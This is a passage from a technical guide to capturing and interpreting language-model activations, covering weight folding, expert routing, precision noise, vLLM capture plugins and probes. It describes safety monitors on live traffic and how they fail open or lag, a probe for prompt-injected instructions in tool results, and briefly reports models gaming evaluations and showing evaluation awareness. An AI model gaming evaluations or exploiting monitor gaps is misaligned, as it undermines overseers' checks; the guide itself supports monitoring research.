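Both versions output 3.5, so a test that only compares outputs passes. But a hook just before the matrix records (2, 0.5) in one version and (1, −1) in the other.

Centering changes the residual stream itself. Because GPT-2's rescaling step, LayerNorm, ignores the average, the streams (4, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1) have the same effect on every later layer. Centering turns the first vector into the second and reduces its length from 4.24 to 2.45. It isn't clear how useful this is. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends centering for anyone who studies the stream's length, because it gives the stream "a meaningful zero". TransformerLens' *further comments*, which contains the original derivation, includes the remark "I have no idea!" about why removing the average would help.

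Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the average. In these models the average affects later layers, so removing it would change the predictions. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore tells developers to turn off centering and offset folding when they fold an RMSNorm.

TransformerLens makes two further changes:

- **Value biases.** Some models add a constant to each attention head's value vectors. A head's attention weights sum to one, so this constant passes through the averaging unchanged, and TransformerLens moves it into the constant for the whole attention part. The attention part's output stays the same, but the results recorded for individual heads change.
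- **Output scores.** Centering the output matrix changes the raw scores but not the probabilities, so a comparison with the original model should use log-probabilities.

### When to use compatibility mode

In TransformerLens 3, `enable_compatibility_mode()` makes all of these changes. The main analyses that need it are the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, and direct logit attribution, which divides an output score among the parts of the model that contributed to it.

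The numbers above show why. Let *W* be the row of the output matrix for one vocabulary entry. Code that skips γ and β and multiplies *x* by the original *W* gets 1 − 3 = −2, although the true score is 3.5. With folded weights, the same multiplication gives 0.5, and adding the stored constant of 3 gives 3.5. Code that applies γ and β itself gets the right score from the original weights, so it doesn't need folding. The tutorial for Tuned Lens, a trained version of the logit lens, turns folding off for this reason.

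| Task | Compatibility mode |
|---|---|
| Logit lens or attribution code that skips γ and β | Yes |
| Logit lens code that applies γ and β itself | No, or turn folding off |
| Probe trained on version 2's default activations | Yes |
| Probe trained on the original model's activations | No |
| Comparing raw scores or generated text with Hugging Face's model | No |
| Checking a new adapter | Names only at first, with `no_processing=True` |

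The `no_processing=True` setting adds version 2's hook names without changing the weights. The project's documentation is inconsistent about when those names are available. They work on any TransformerBridge according to the TransformerLens migration guide, but the compatibility mode page lists them as registered only after compatibility mode is enabled. A developer who needs the old names with the original weights should use this setting.

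The full call edits the model's weights in place, so a second call on the same model processes weights that the first has already changed. Reloading the model is the only way to recover the original weights. Calling it twice is an easy mistake in a notebook, where people often rerun cells. The model's `compatibility_mode` attribute becomes `True` after the first call, so the code can check it before calling again.

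Even in compatibility mode, the same hook name can return different activations in different models. `blocks.0.hook_attn_in` usually gives the residual stream before rescaling, but in models such as OLMo 2, which rescale elsewhere in the layer, it gives the stream after attention.

### Tokens that go to different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have several alternative MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. This makes the model unusually sensitive to rounding. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, gives an example in which two programs use the same weights, but one sends a token to experts 2 and 7 and the other sends it to experts 2 and 8. If experts 7 and 8 score 0.5001 and 0.5000, an error of 0.0002 can reverse their order.

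Two programs running the same mixture-of-experts model often send the same text to different experts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in one program, then ran the same text through the model in another. The selected experts differed in about 10% of router decisions, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

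A developer who generates text in a serving engine and captures activations later in Transformers faces the same problem. They can check for it by saving the experts chosen in each run and comparing them before comparing activations. If the choices differ, the second run can reuse the first run's choices while computing its own weighting of those experts. When Ma and colleagues did this, the gap between the two programs' token probabilities (measured as KL divergence) fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they found for a similar model without experts. Hugging Face's *MoE routing capture and replay recipe* explains how to do this in Transformers, including with choices saved by vLLM.

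An average error can hide these switches between experts. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the error in Mixtral's output scores at half precision, but a few tokens sent to the wrong expert could have much larger errors. The maintainers recommend leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

### Reduced precision

Developers usually run large models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. One such format, bfloat16, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but is less precise. Another, float16, is more precise than bfloat16 but can't hold anything above 65,504. In every format the computer rounds each partial sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on how many texts are in the batch.

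*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports how much changing only the batch size alters the hidden states at the end of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In bfloat16, the vectors moved by about 1% of their length in Llama and Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16 the change was about eight times smaller, and in float32 nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's vectors were identical. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore suits float32 tests, but in bfloat16 it would reject correct captures.

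This much noise has little effect on probes. Across all the changes in batch size and precision, only 0.076% of their verdicts at the end of the prompt changed. Rounding is a bigger problem when the model generates text, because it can change which token the model picks. In bfloat16, when the batch size changed, the two runs had diverged by the twentieth generated token in 25% of texts. Where the tokens had diverged, the probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases.

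A fair comparison must therefore feed the same tokens to both runs instead of letting each generate its own. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) uses this design, with a 32-bit run as the reference for each layer. PyTorch's settings for reproducible results don't make different number formats agree. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), switching between strict and loose settings didn't change any format's outputs, and bfloat16 and float16 still disagreed.

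Values too large for the format cause a more serious failure. When Khatri ran Gemma in float16, every hidden state at the three deeper layers in the study came out as NaN, the marker for an invalid number. The prompt's values at layer 3 were still finite, so a check of that layer alone would have passed. Converting the saved array to 32-bit numbers doesn't recover the lost values.

### Padding and start markers

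Texts in a batch usually have different lengths, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, index `-1` selects a padding token in every text except the longest. The hook in the "truth" example used this index, which is safe for one prompt but would edit padding instead of the last real token in the shorter texts of a right-padded batch. Padding on the left avoids this, but GPT-2 adds a vector for each position, so the code must correct the position numbers and block attention to the padding to keep a text's activations from changing. To test this, the developer can run a short text alone and again beside a longer one, then compare the activations at the short text's real tokens.

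A start-of-text marker shifts every later token by one position. In the France prompt, position 4 is " France" if the marker is present and the comma if it isn't. Only some software adds the marker automatically, and if a chat template already contains one, the model can receive two. Decoding the tokens back into text may not reveal the difference, because many programs hide special tokens. Printing and comparing the token IDs from both programs will reveal it.

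### What the libraries' own tests cover

nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model:

1. Module outputs have the expected shapes.
2. Attention weights sum to one, if the developer has turned them on.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality, meaning that a change affects only what the model computes afterwards.

Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. They would not catch vLLM's postponed addition, for example, because the MLP's output has the same shape as the stream and changing it also changes the final output. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that a model may alter its attention weights after the point where nnterp reads them. Loading with `allow_dispatch=False` skips some of the checks. nnterp also warns users if their versions of nnsight and Transformers are untested, and they can run the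 tests themselves with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

TransformerLens tests its code on several versions of the same model, which helps to locate an error:

| Version of the model | Weights | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerBridge | Original | Agreement with Hugging Face |
| TransformerBridge in compatibility mode | Processed | Agreement with HookedTransformer's defaults |
| TransformerBridge with `no_processing=True` | Original | Old hook names and their behaviour |
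| HookedTransformer | One copy processed, one not | Reference for the other versions |

If an error appears only with processed weights, the processing is the likely cause. If it also appears with `no_processing=True`, the adapter and the hooks are worth checking. TransformerLens' *Contributing* says the maintainers have quarantined HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, so HookedTransformer is now a weaker reference. Larson describes a separate suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. An output comparison could still miss a hook attached to the wrong place, since reading a value doesn't change the result.

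### A checklist

The cheapest checks come first, and a failure at one step makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. Write down the model, library versions, number format, batch size and any weight processing.
2. Print the token numbers, including padding and start markers, and confirm that both programs receive the same ones.
3. Count how often each hook runs. Check the exact shape of every array, and look for NaN or infinite values at every layer.
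4. Subtract the stream before a layer from the stream after it. In GPT-2 and Llama, the difference should equal the attention output plus the MLP output. This catches the postponed addition without a second program.
5. Apply the final rescaling step and output matrix to the last hidden state, and compare the result with the model's own scores. Skip the rescaling if the software has already done it.
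6. Capture the same layers with unmodified Transformers, using 32-bit numbers and unprocessed weights. Compare the first, middle and last layers token by token. For a mixture-of-experts model, compare the chosen experts first.
7. Switch to the number format for the real experiment. Change only the batch size to measure the normal noise, then set the tolerance above it.
8. Turn on weight processing if the analysis needs it, and check that the log-probabilities still match.
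9. Save one small batch with its activations, and repeat the comparison after every upgrade.

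## Capturing activations from large models and live traffic

The checks so far need only a few short texts. A real dataset is much larger, and the first obstacle is often disk space. Suppose a developer wants the hidden states for one million tokens from a model whose residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so one layer needs

1,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 16.4 GB

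and all 80 layers need about 1.3 TB. A million tokens isn't even a large dataset. It could be 2,000 texts of 500 tokens each, and what the developer keeps from them makes an enormous difference:

| What the developer keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token, 80 layers | 1.3 TB |
| Every token, one layer | 16.4 GB |
| Last token of each text, 80 layers | 2.6 GB |
| Last token of each text, one layer | 33 MB |
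| One 32-bit probe score per token, no hidden states | 4 MB |

A probe applied to a whole prompt may need only the last token's activations, because attention can bring in information from all the earlier tokens. A developer who doesn't know which layer to use can save activations from all 80 layers for a sample of 10,000 tokens, which takes 13 GB, then compare the layers and capture only the best one for the full dataset. If the probe already exists, the server can run it and save only the scores, but training a different probe later means running the model again.

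Compression helps less. Lossless compression, which recovers every number exactly, can barely shrink the last few binary digits of each activation because they look almost random. Saving 16-bit activations in a 32-bit format doubles every hidden-state figure in the table.

The activations also have to leave the GPU. In a model with 80 layers, each token produces 1.3 MB of hidden states, so a server that processes 10,000 tokens per second would have to move 13 GB per second to main memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, identify the connection between the GPU and main memory as the limit on continuous capture. If activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them, they accumulate in GPU memory and eventually block the model.

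### Which row belongs to which request

In an ordinary Transformers run, the hidden states form an array with separate axes for text and token, and each text keeps the same index until the run ends. Serving engines such as vLLM work differently because requests arrive and finish at different times.

An engine handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens at a time. During decoding, it generates the reply, usually one token per step, and feeds each new token back into the model. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, it keeps them in GPU memory in a KV cache.

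With continuous batching, the engine chooses a new batch at every step, so part of the GPU doesn't sit idle when short replies finish before long ones. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the engine mixes prefill and decoding tokens from different requests in one array with a row per token. The array has no axis for the request. Requests join and leave between steps, and the engine may split a long prompt across several steps, so row 0 can belong to one user now and another user a few milliseconds later.

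This breaks code that works in a notebook. For example, a hook that edits the last row would steer whichever request the scheduler put last.

The hook therefore has to work out again at every step which request each row belongs to. Khatri gives an algorithm for this in *Undercurrent*. It goes through the requests in the order the engine arranged them and takes three numbers for each from the engine's records: *n*, the number of the request's tokens in this step; *c*, the number of its tokens the model has already processed; and *P*, the length of its prompt.

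For example, a single step might include two requests. Request A has a five-token prompt (P = 5) and is generating a reply. The model has already processed the prompt and two generated tokens (c = 7), and is now processing the third generated token (n = 1). Request B has a seven-token prompt (P = 7). The model processed the first four tokens in the previous step (c = 4) and is now processing the last three (n = 3).

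1. Start at row 0. A has one token in this step, so it owns row 0 only.
2. Add *c* to get the token's position in A's text, which is 7 (counting from zero). This is at least *P*, so the token is part of the reply. Subtracting *P* gives 2, which means the third generated token.
3. Move down by A's *n* to row 1. B has three tokens, so it owns rows 1, 2 and 3.
4. B's positions are 4, 5 and 6. All are below 7, so these are prompt tokens, and position 6 is the last one.

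| Row | Request | Position in its text | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 7 | Third generated token |
| 1 | B | 4 | Prompt |
| 2 | B | 5 | Prompt |
| 3 | B | 6 | Last prompt token |

A probe that reads the end of B's prompt should get row 3. If A finishes after this step and no other request arrives, B's first generated token will be in row 0 of the next step. A hook that still treated row 0 as A's would attribute one user's activations to another.

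The first hook to run in a step can do this calculation and share the result with the others, because the rows keep their order through all the layers. Khatri's library does this, and stops with an error if it finds an unknown request. Its tests use handwritten step layouts, including prompts split across steps, rows that change owner and requests that skip a step.

Captured activations may be missing some prompt tokens. Many engines reuse the KV cache when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a long system prompt. The model then skips the shared tokens, so a developer who wants their hidden states has to turn the reuse off.

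### vLLM-Lens

The UK's AI Security Institute has released a vLLM plugin that does this bookkeeping for researchers. Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, describes three places where the plugin inserts its own code:

1. **When a request arrives.** The user adds an argument to an ordinary vLLM request, such as `output_residual_stream` with a list of layers, or `apply_steering_vectors`. The plugin takes out these arguments, attaches hooks if none are in place, and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's worker processes, of which there is usually one per GPU.
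2. **While the model runs.** The hooks read vLLM's list of boundaries between requests, which for the step above would be 0, 1 and 4, and apply each operation only to the rows of the request that asked for it. They move captured activations to main memory and compress them losslessly.
3. **Before the reply goes out.** The plugin collects the activations from the workers and attaches them to the reply. vLLM often processes more tokens than it needs before it stops, so the plugin trims the extra activations, just as vLLM trims the extra tokens.

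One batch can contain a request with a probe, another with steering and a third with neither. Previously, researchers often generated text in vLLM and then reloaded the model in Transformers to study its activations.

Large models also complicate capture because they don't fit on one GPU. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the GPUs add up their partial results after attention and again after the MLP. Every GPU then has the same residual stream, so vLLM-Lens captures it from only one. Steering has to run on every GPU, or their copies of the residual stream would differ. MLP neurons are harder to capture because each GPU computes only a share of them. vLLM-Lens avoids this problem by working only with the residual stream, so a developer who wants other activations has to edit its source code or use another library. The vLLM-Lens developers have said they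 are working on an interface in the style of Garçon, Anthropic's early internal tool.

They also compared the speed of vLLM-Lens with other libraries on a single GPU. Each library generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no capture.

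Most of vLLM-Lens's speed advantage over Transformers comes from vLLM itself, which the developers estimate is roughly ten times as fast. They warn that the comparison may have favoured vLLM-Lens because they ran it on the same cluster they had used to optimise the tool. The other libraries ran on default settings, with a simple search for the largest batch that fitted in memory. The test didn't cover nnsight's remote execution. It also didn't apply different operations to different requests in one batch, which vLLM-Lens was designed to do, so it may understate the tool's benefit for that kind of work.

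The speed gap between nnsight and vLLM-Lens was already narrowing when the vLLM-Lens developers ran their tests. The nnsight team had rewritten its vLLM support in December 2025 and added tensor parallelism, and a faster version was in development. In a provisional trial, that version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. NDIF's current nnsight package, version 0.8.4, still includes a vLLM wrapper. The 10.6-fold difference was measured with version 0.6.3, so it makes sense for anyone choosing between the two now to time both on their own task.

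vLLM-Lens has a clearer case on models that need several machines. Researchers had recently found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated, but had not found the same in smaller models. To study such behaviour, they need tools that run on the large ones. The vLLM-Lens developers timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column multiplies the time by the number of GPUs:

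| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

A researcher waits about twice as long for the trillion-parameter model as for Gemma, but uses eighteen times as much GPU time. All the models except Gemma are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a dense model of the same size would take longer. These results don't include a comparison with nnsight because its vLLM version ran out of memory in the multi-machine setup, even with small models.

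### Sending the experiment to the model

Few researchers have sixteen H100 GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Much more capable open models existed by then. The researchers suggest that the cost and engineering work of running them were part of the reason.

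An nnsight trace with `remote=True` runs on NDIF's shared cluster, where the models are already loaded, and sends back only the saved values. Garçon also ran models remotely, but it let users run any code, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF restricts what user code can do, so many people can share one copy.

The researchers compared NDIF with a cluster node that users set up themselves, using OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters. Setup time on the user's node grew almost in proportion to model size, because the weights had to load first, but it was negligible on NDIF. Communication with NDIF added roughly the same delay to each activation-patching request at every model size, and the service was faster overall for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The comparison used a single batch of 32 sentences, and users may also have to wait for one another when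 the shared service is busy.

A service could instead send hidden states to users, who would run their experiments on their own computers. Petals, which spreads a model's layers over many contributors' computers, works this way. When a user patches an activation in Petals, their computer receives the hidden states at the chosen layer, changes them and sends them back to run through the remaining layers, whereas NDIF makes the change on the server.

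Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU, connected at about 60 MB per second. The speeds were similar for ordinary runs, in which both systems returned the final hidden states. NDIF was much faster for activation patching, where it returned only the measurement of interest, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words.

Suppose the 32 sentences had 15 tokens each and the model had the width of 8,192 from the storage example. One layer's hidden states would total 7.9 MB and take 0.13 seconds to send in each direction. The measurement for each sentence is a single number, so the server only has to return 32 numbers instead of nearly four million. At the same speed, downloading the 1.3 TB from the start of this section would take six hours.

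A remote trace gives no advantage if the user saves every hidden state and analyses them locally, since the same data still has to cross the network. It is better to apply the probe or compute the average inside the trace. NDIF offers only open-weight models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could use the same design for proprietary models without handing over the weights.

### Probes on live traffic

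A monitor meant to stop a harmful reply has only the time between two tokens to get its activations, while researchers can wait a minute for theirs. In Khatri's library, a developer lists the layers and token positions each probe reads and chooses one of two ways to run the probe.

An inline probe runs while the engine waits. It can end the request, but any time it takes delays the next token. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue and runs on another thread while the model keeps generating. It can log or flag a problem but can't stop the reply, which may be finished before the probe produces a result. In both cases, the library creates a new probe for every request, so a probe that accumulates evidence over a reply doesn't combine evidence from different users.

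Khatri estimates the delay that inline probes add to each step as

delay ≈ Σ mₑ (t_c + tₑ)

The sum runs over the inline probes *e*. Here mₑ is the number of activations probe *e* reads in the step, t_c is the time to copy one activation to main memory, and tₑ is the time probe *e* takes to process one activation.

Khatri measured how much time probes add when GPT-2 generates text on a laptop processor. Each probe was a small neural network with random weights, which takes about as much computation as a trained classifier. One probe took 0.16 milliseconds per activation, and eight, each reading one layer, took 1.28 milliseconds per token. GPT-2 needed about 47 milliseconds to generate a token, so the eight probes added 2.7%. Total throughput was too noisy to show this increase. Every configuration with probes came within 7% of the run without them, and several were slightly faster.

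These figures don't apply to a GPU server. Khatri has not measured GPU overhead and expects inline probes to take up a larger share of each step there, since the steps are much shorter. If a GPU took 10 milliseconds per step and the eight probes were no faster, they would add almost 13%. The formula implies even higher overhead under continuous batching, because mₑ then counts the rows of every monitored request. With 50 requests generating at once, the same probes would take 64 milliseconds per step if they processed the rows one at a time.

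#### When a probe is late

An operator can set a time limit for an inline probe and decide what happens when the probe exceeds it or crashes. The system can either fail open, which lets the reply continue unchecked, or fail closed, which ends the request. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitoring and failing closed for safety checks, where a reply cut short does less harm than an unchecked one. If the system fails closed, an overloaded probe will also cut off innocent users.

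After five failures in a row, the library logs a warning and stops applying the time limit to that probe. The probe then runs in the default mode, which waits until the probe finishes. This seems an odd choice for a probe that fails because it is slow, since each step could now take longer than the limit allowed. An operator who relies on failing closed should test this case before deployment.

On vLLM, a slow inline probe delays every request in the batch, including those without a probe. Khatri therefore advises against timed waits on a busy vLLM server and suggests asynchronous probes or the default mode.

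Stopping a request also takes time. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model produces at least one more token after the probe flags the request, and possibly a few under heavy load. If vLLM's core runs in a separate process, the probe's result can arrive another step late. An operator who can't let users see those tokens has to hold back the end of the reply until the probe has cleared it. Transformers has a similar delay. In one of Khatri's tests there, a toxicity probe flagged an insult while the model was still processing the prompt, and generation stopped after one token, a line break.

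Asynchronous probes can fall behind as well. Khatri gave one an artificial delay of 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 took per token, and a queue with room for four activations. The table shows what happened under three rules for a full queue:

| When the queue is full | Activations processed, out of 1,008 | Median time to last token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
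| No probe, for comparison | – | 2.96 s | 21.3 |
| Drop the oldest activation | 479 | 2.67 s | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest activation | 503 | 2.69 s | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 5.96 s | 9.9 |

Dropping activations kept generation at about its normal speed but lost half the data. Making the model wait kept all the data and cut throughput by more than half, which might be fine for collecting a dataset overnight but not for a chat service. Dropping the oldest activations suits a monitor that tracks what the model is doing now, while dropping the newest preserves the start of the reply.

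Khatri calls the vLLM part of the library experimental. It supports only one minor version of vLLM, and Khatri has validated it with a single model worker. It also has to run without CUDA graphs, because these replay recorded GPU operations without running Python hooks. Without the graphs, vLLM loses some of its speed, since the CPU has to launch each operation separately.

### Keeping the engine's optimisations

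Three other systems put the capture step inside the recorded graph, so it runs each time the engine replays the graph. They differ mainly in what they do with the captured activations.

DMI-Lib, a system from Yu and colleagues, exports activations by using a small GPU operation to copy them to a reserved buffer. The model continues immediately while a separate process moves the copy to main memory. When the buffer fills up, the operator can either make the model wait or stop recording some requests. Yu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for offline batches and about 6% on average for a moderately busy online service. The slowdown stays small only while the connection to main memory has enough bandwidth for the activations. Beyond that point, performance approaches that of ordinary copying.

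Capturing an activation can change the model's output. Compilers speed up models by merging several operations into one, so the value between them is never written to the GPU's main memory in 16-bit form. A capture point between those operations forces the GPU to round the value to 16 bits and write it out. In Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM, most capture points left the output bit-for-bit identical, but capturing queries or keys changed it slightly in bfloat16. Comparing outputs with and without the capture shows whether this has happened.

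IBM's plugin, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and can capture hidden states, capture queries and keys, or steer the model. A configuration file lists the layers and positions. One example probe is for agents, which are models that use tools such as web search. Before the agent acts, the probe reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and estimates whether a malicious instruction in a tool's result is about to determine the next action.

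Blum and colleagues' system runs the probe on the GPU, where the activation already is, so only the result has to leave. It can also act on that result during the same step. In their main example, a small program compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a stored direction. If the two are similar enough, the program adds, at layers 15 to 23, a vector that makes the model refuse. The result of the comparison stays in GPU memory between those layers. Operators can switch such programs on for individual requests, and Blum and colleagues measured no slowdown from programs that were installed but switched off. They report up to a hundred times less overhead than existing frameworks. Developers have less freedom, however, because they have to use one of fifteen supplied GPU operations or write a new one, whereas Khatri's probes are ordinary Python.

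Attention weights can't be read directly, even inside the graph, because FlashAttention never stores the full table. Ko and colleagues instead save the queries and keys and recompute only the weights they need. Their example for detecting malicious instructions uses 41 heads of an IBM Granite model and only the last token's query, so it computes one row of weights per head.

Blum and colleagues modify FlashAttention so that it also outputs every attention weight above a threshold. Each weight is a token's share of a total, which isn't available until FlashAttention has processed the last block of text. But every token adds a positive amount to the total, so a token's share can only shrink as more blocks are processed. The modified version can therefore permanently drop any token whose share is already below the threshold.

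Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the first block has two tokens that contribute 6 and 1. Their shares are 0.86 and 0.14, so the program keeps the first as a candidate and drops the second. The next block's tokens contribute 3 and 20, which brings the total to 30. Their shares are 0.10 and 0.67, so only the 20 becomes a candidate. After the last block, the program checks the candidates against the final total. The 6 now has a share of 0.20, so the program drops it and outputs a single weight, 0.67, with the positions of the two tokens it connects.

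## Turning activations into something a person can read

A developer who has captured the right activations still has only unlabelled numbers. Five methods turn them into words, scores or descriptions:

| Method | What it needs besides the model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | The tokens each layer favours |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | A score for one chosen property |
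| Sparse autoencoder | A second network trained on a huge number of activations | A few active features from a long learned list |
| Neurons read directly | A description of each neuron | The active neurons, with their descriptions |
| Verbal describer | A second language model trained to read activations | Answers or free text |

### The logit lens

A language model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies it earlier. For the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ,

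scores = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is its output matrix. The result is one score per vocabulary entry. A developer who repeats this at every layer of GPT-2 can see where " French" takes the lead on the France prompt. The method needs no training, and each reading costs a single matrix multiplication.

The logit lens works only if the middle layers store information in the same form as the last one. Suppose the stream has two numbers and there is no rescaling. The output matrix scores " French" by the first number and " German" by the second. After a middle layer the stream is (0, 3), so the lens gives " French" 0 and " German" 3. The later layers then add twice the second number to the first and cancel the second. The stream ends at (6, 0), so the model outputs " French". The middle layer already contained the information behind that answer, but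 the lens decoded it as " German".

Tuned Lens corrects for this by training a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ for each layer, so that W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. But the trained matrix can learn to predict the answer from information that the model hasn't yet used.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version from Anthropic, the J-lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie explains the calculation in *J-space, open models*. It measures how the final layer changes in response to a small change in the stream at layer ℓ. Averaging these responses over many prompts and positions gives a matrix J_ℓ, and the scores are W_U J_ℓ h_ℓ. In the two-number example, J_ℓ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so the J-lens gives " French" 6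 and " German" 0, as the full model does. But real layers respond differently to different inputs, so the average response can be wrong for a particular prompt.

Most of the variants surveyed in *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) also return a ranking of tokens. An idea such as "the user is probably joking" has no token of its own, so at best a developer sees a few related words and has to guess the rest.

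### Linear probes

A developer who knows which property to look for can train a probe. To detect harmful requests, for example, they might collect 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, capture the hidden state *h* at the last token of each, and fit a vector *w* and a number *b* so that

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for the others. If w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), then w·h + b = 1.5 and p = 0.82. With y = 1 for a harmful prompt and y = 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

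average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because a hidden state often has more numbers than the dataset has examples. With a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, the probe has 8,193 adjustable values, enough to fit almost any labelling of 2,000 prompts, including a random one. Accuracy on the training prompts therefore means very little. The developer should choose the layer on a second set of prompts and measure accuracy on a third set, preferably from a different source.

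Fitting a probe takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Producing the labels takes more work, and most of the ways a probe can mislead come from them. If the harmful prompts in the dataset are mostly short and the harmless ones long, the probe may learn to detect length. Even with perfect labels, an accurate probe shows only that the information is present at that layer. Finding out whether the model uses it requires changing the activation. The accuracy of a larger, nonlinear probe is even weaker evidence that the model uses the property, because the probe can compute it from other information in the hidden state.

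Probes can also raise mostly false alarms when the event they detect is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and runs on 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of features from unlabelled activations, on the assumption from the superposition hypothesis that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions. Its encoder turns the activation into feature strengths:

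f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* is much longer than *h*, often by a factor of 16 or more, but most of its entries are zero for any one input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. In the classic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the active features.

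A small example shows how the L1 penalty produces sparsity. The activation (2, 2) can be rebuilt exactly from two features along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 2, giving a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. A single diagonal feature, (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it exactly, with strength 2.83 and a penalty of 2.83, so training favours the diagonal. The length of each feature is fixed because otherwise a feature of (100, 100) could rebuild the activation with a strength of only 0.02, and the penalty would almost vanish.

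The example also shows how an SAE can be misleading. Suppose the first axis means "written in French" and the second means "mentions a dog". A French text about a dog gives (2, 2), and the sparsest description of it is a single "French text about a dog" feature. If the SAE has a feature to spare, training may use it for this combination even though the model handles the two properties separately.

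The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With the diagonal feature alone, training minimises (2.83 − f)² + λf, so the best strength f is 2.83 − λ/2. For λ = 0.4 this is 2.63, and the reconstruction is (1.86, 1.86) instead of (2, 2). Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping only the *k* strongest features, or by penalising the number of active features. They still favour the diagonal because it needs only one feature instead of two.

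#### What an SAE leaves out

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. The unexplained variance can still matter a great deal to the model's predictions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024), OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, and its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

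Some features are also dead, meaning they never activate on a large sample of text. In Anthropic's smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has one million features, about 2% were dead. In the largest, which has 34 million, about 65% were, so an SAE's total feature count can be a poor guide to how many working features it has.

A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. Its encoder reads the MLP's input *x*, and its decoder predicts the MLP's output:

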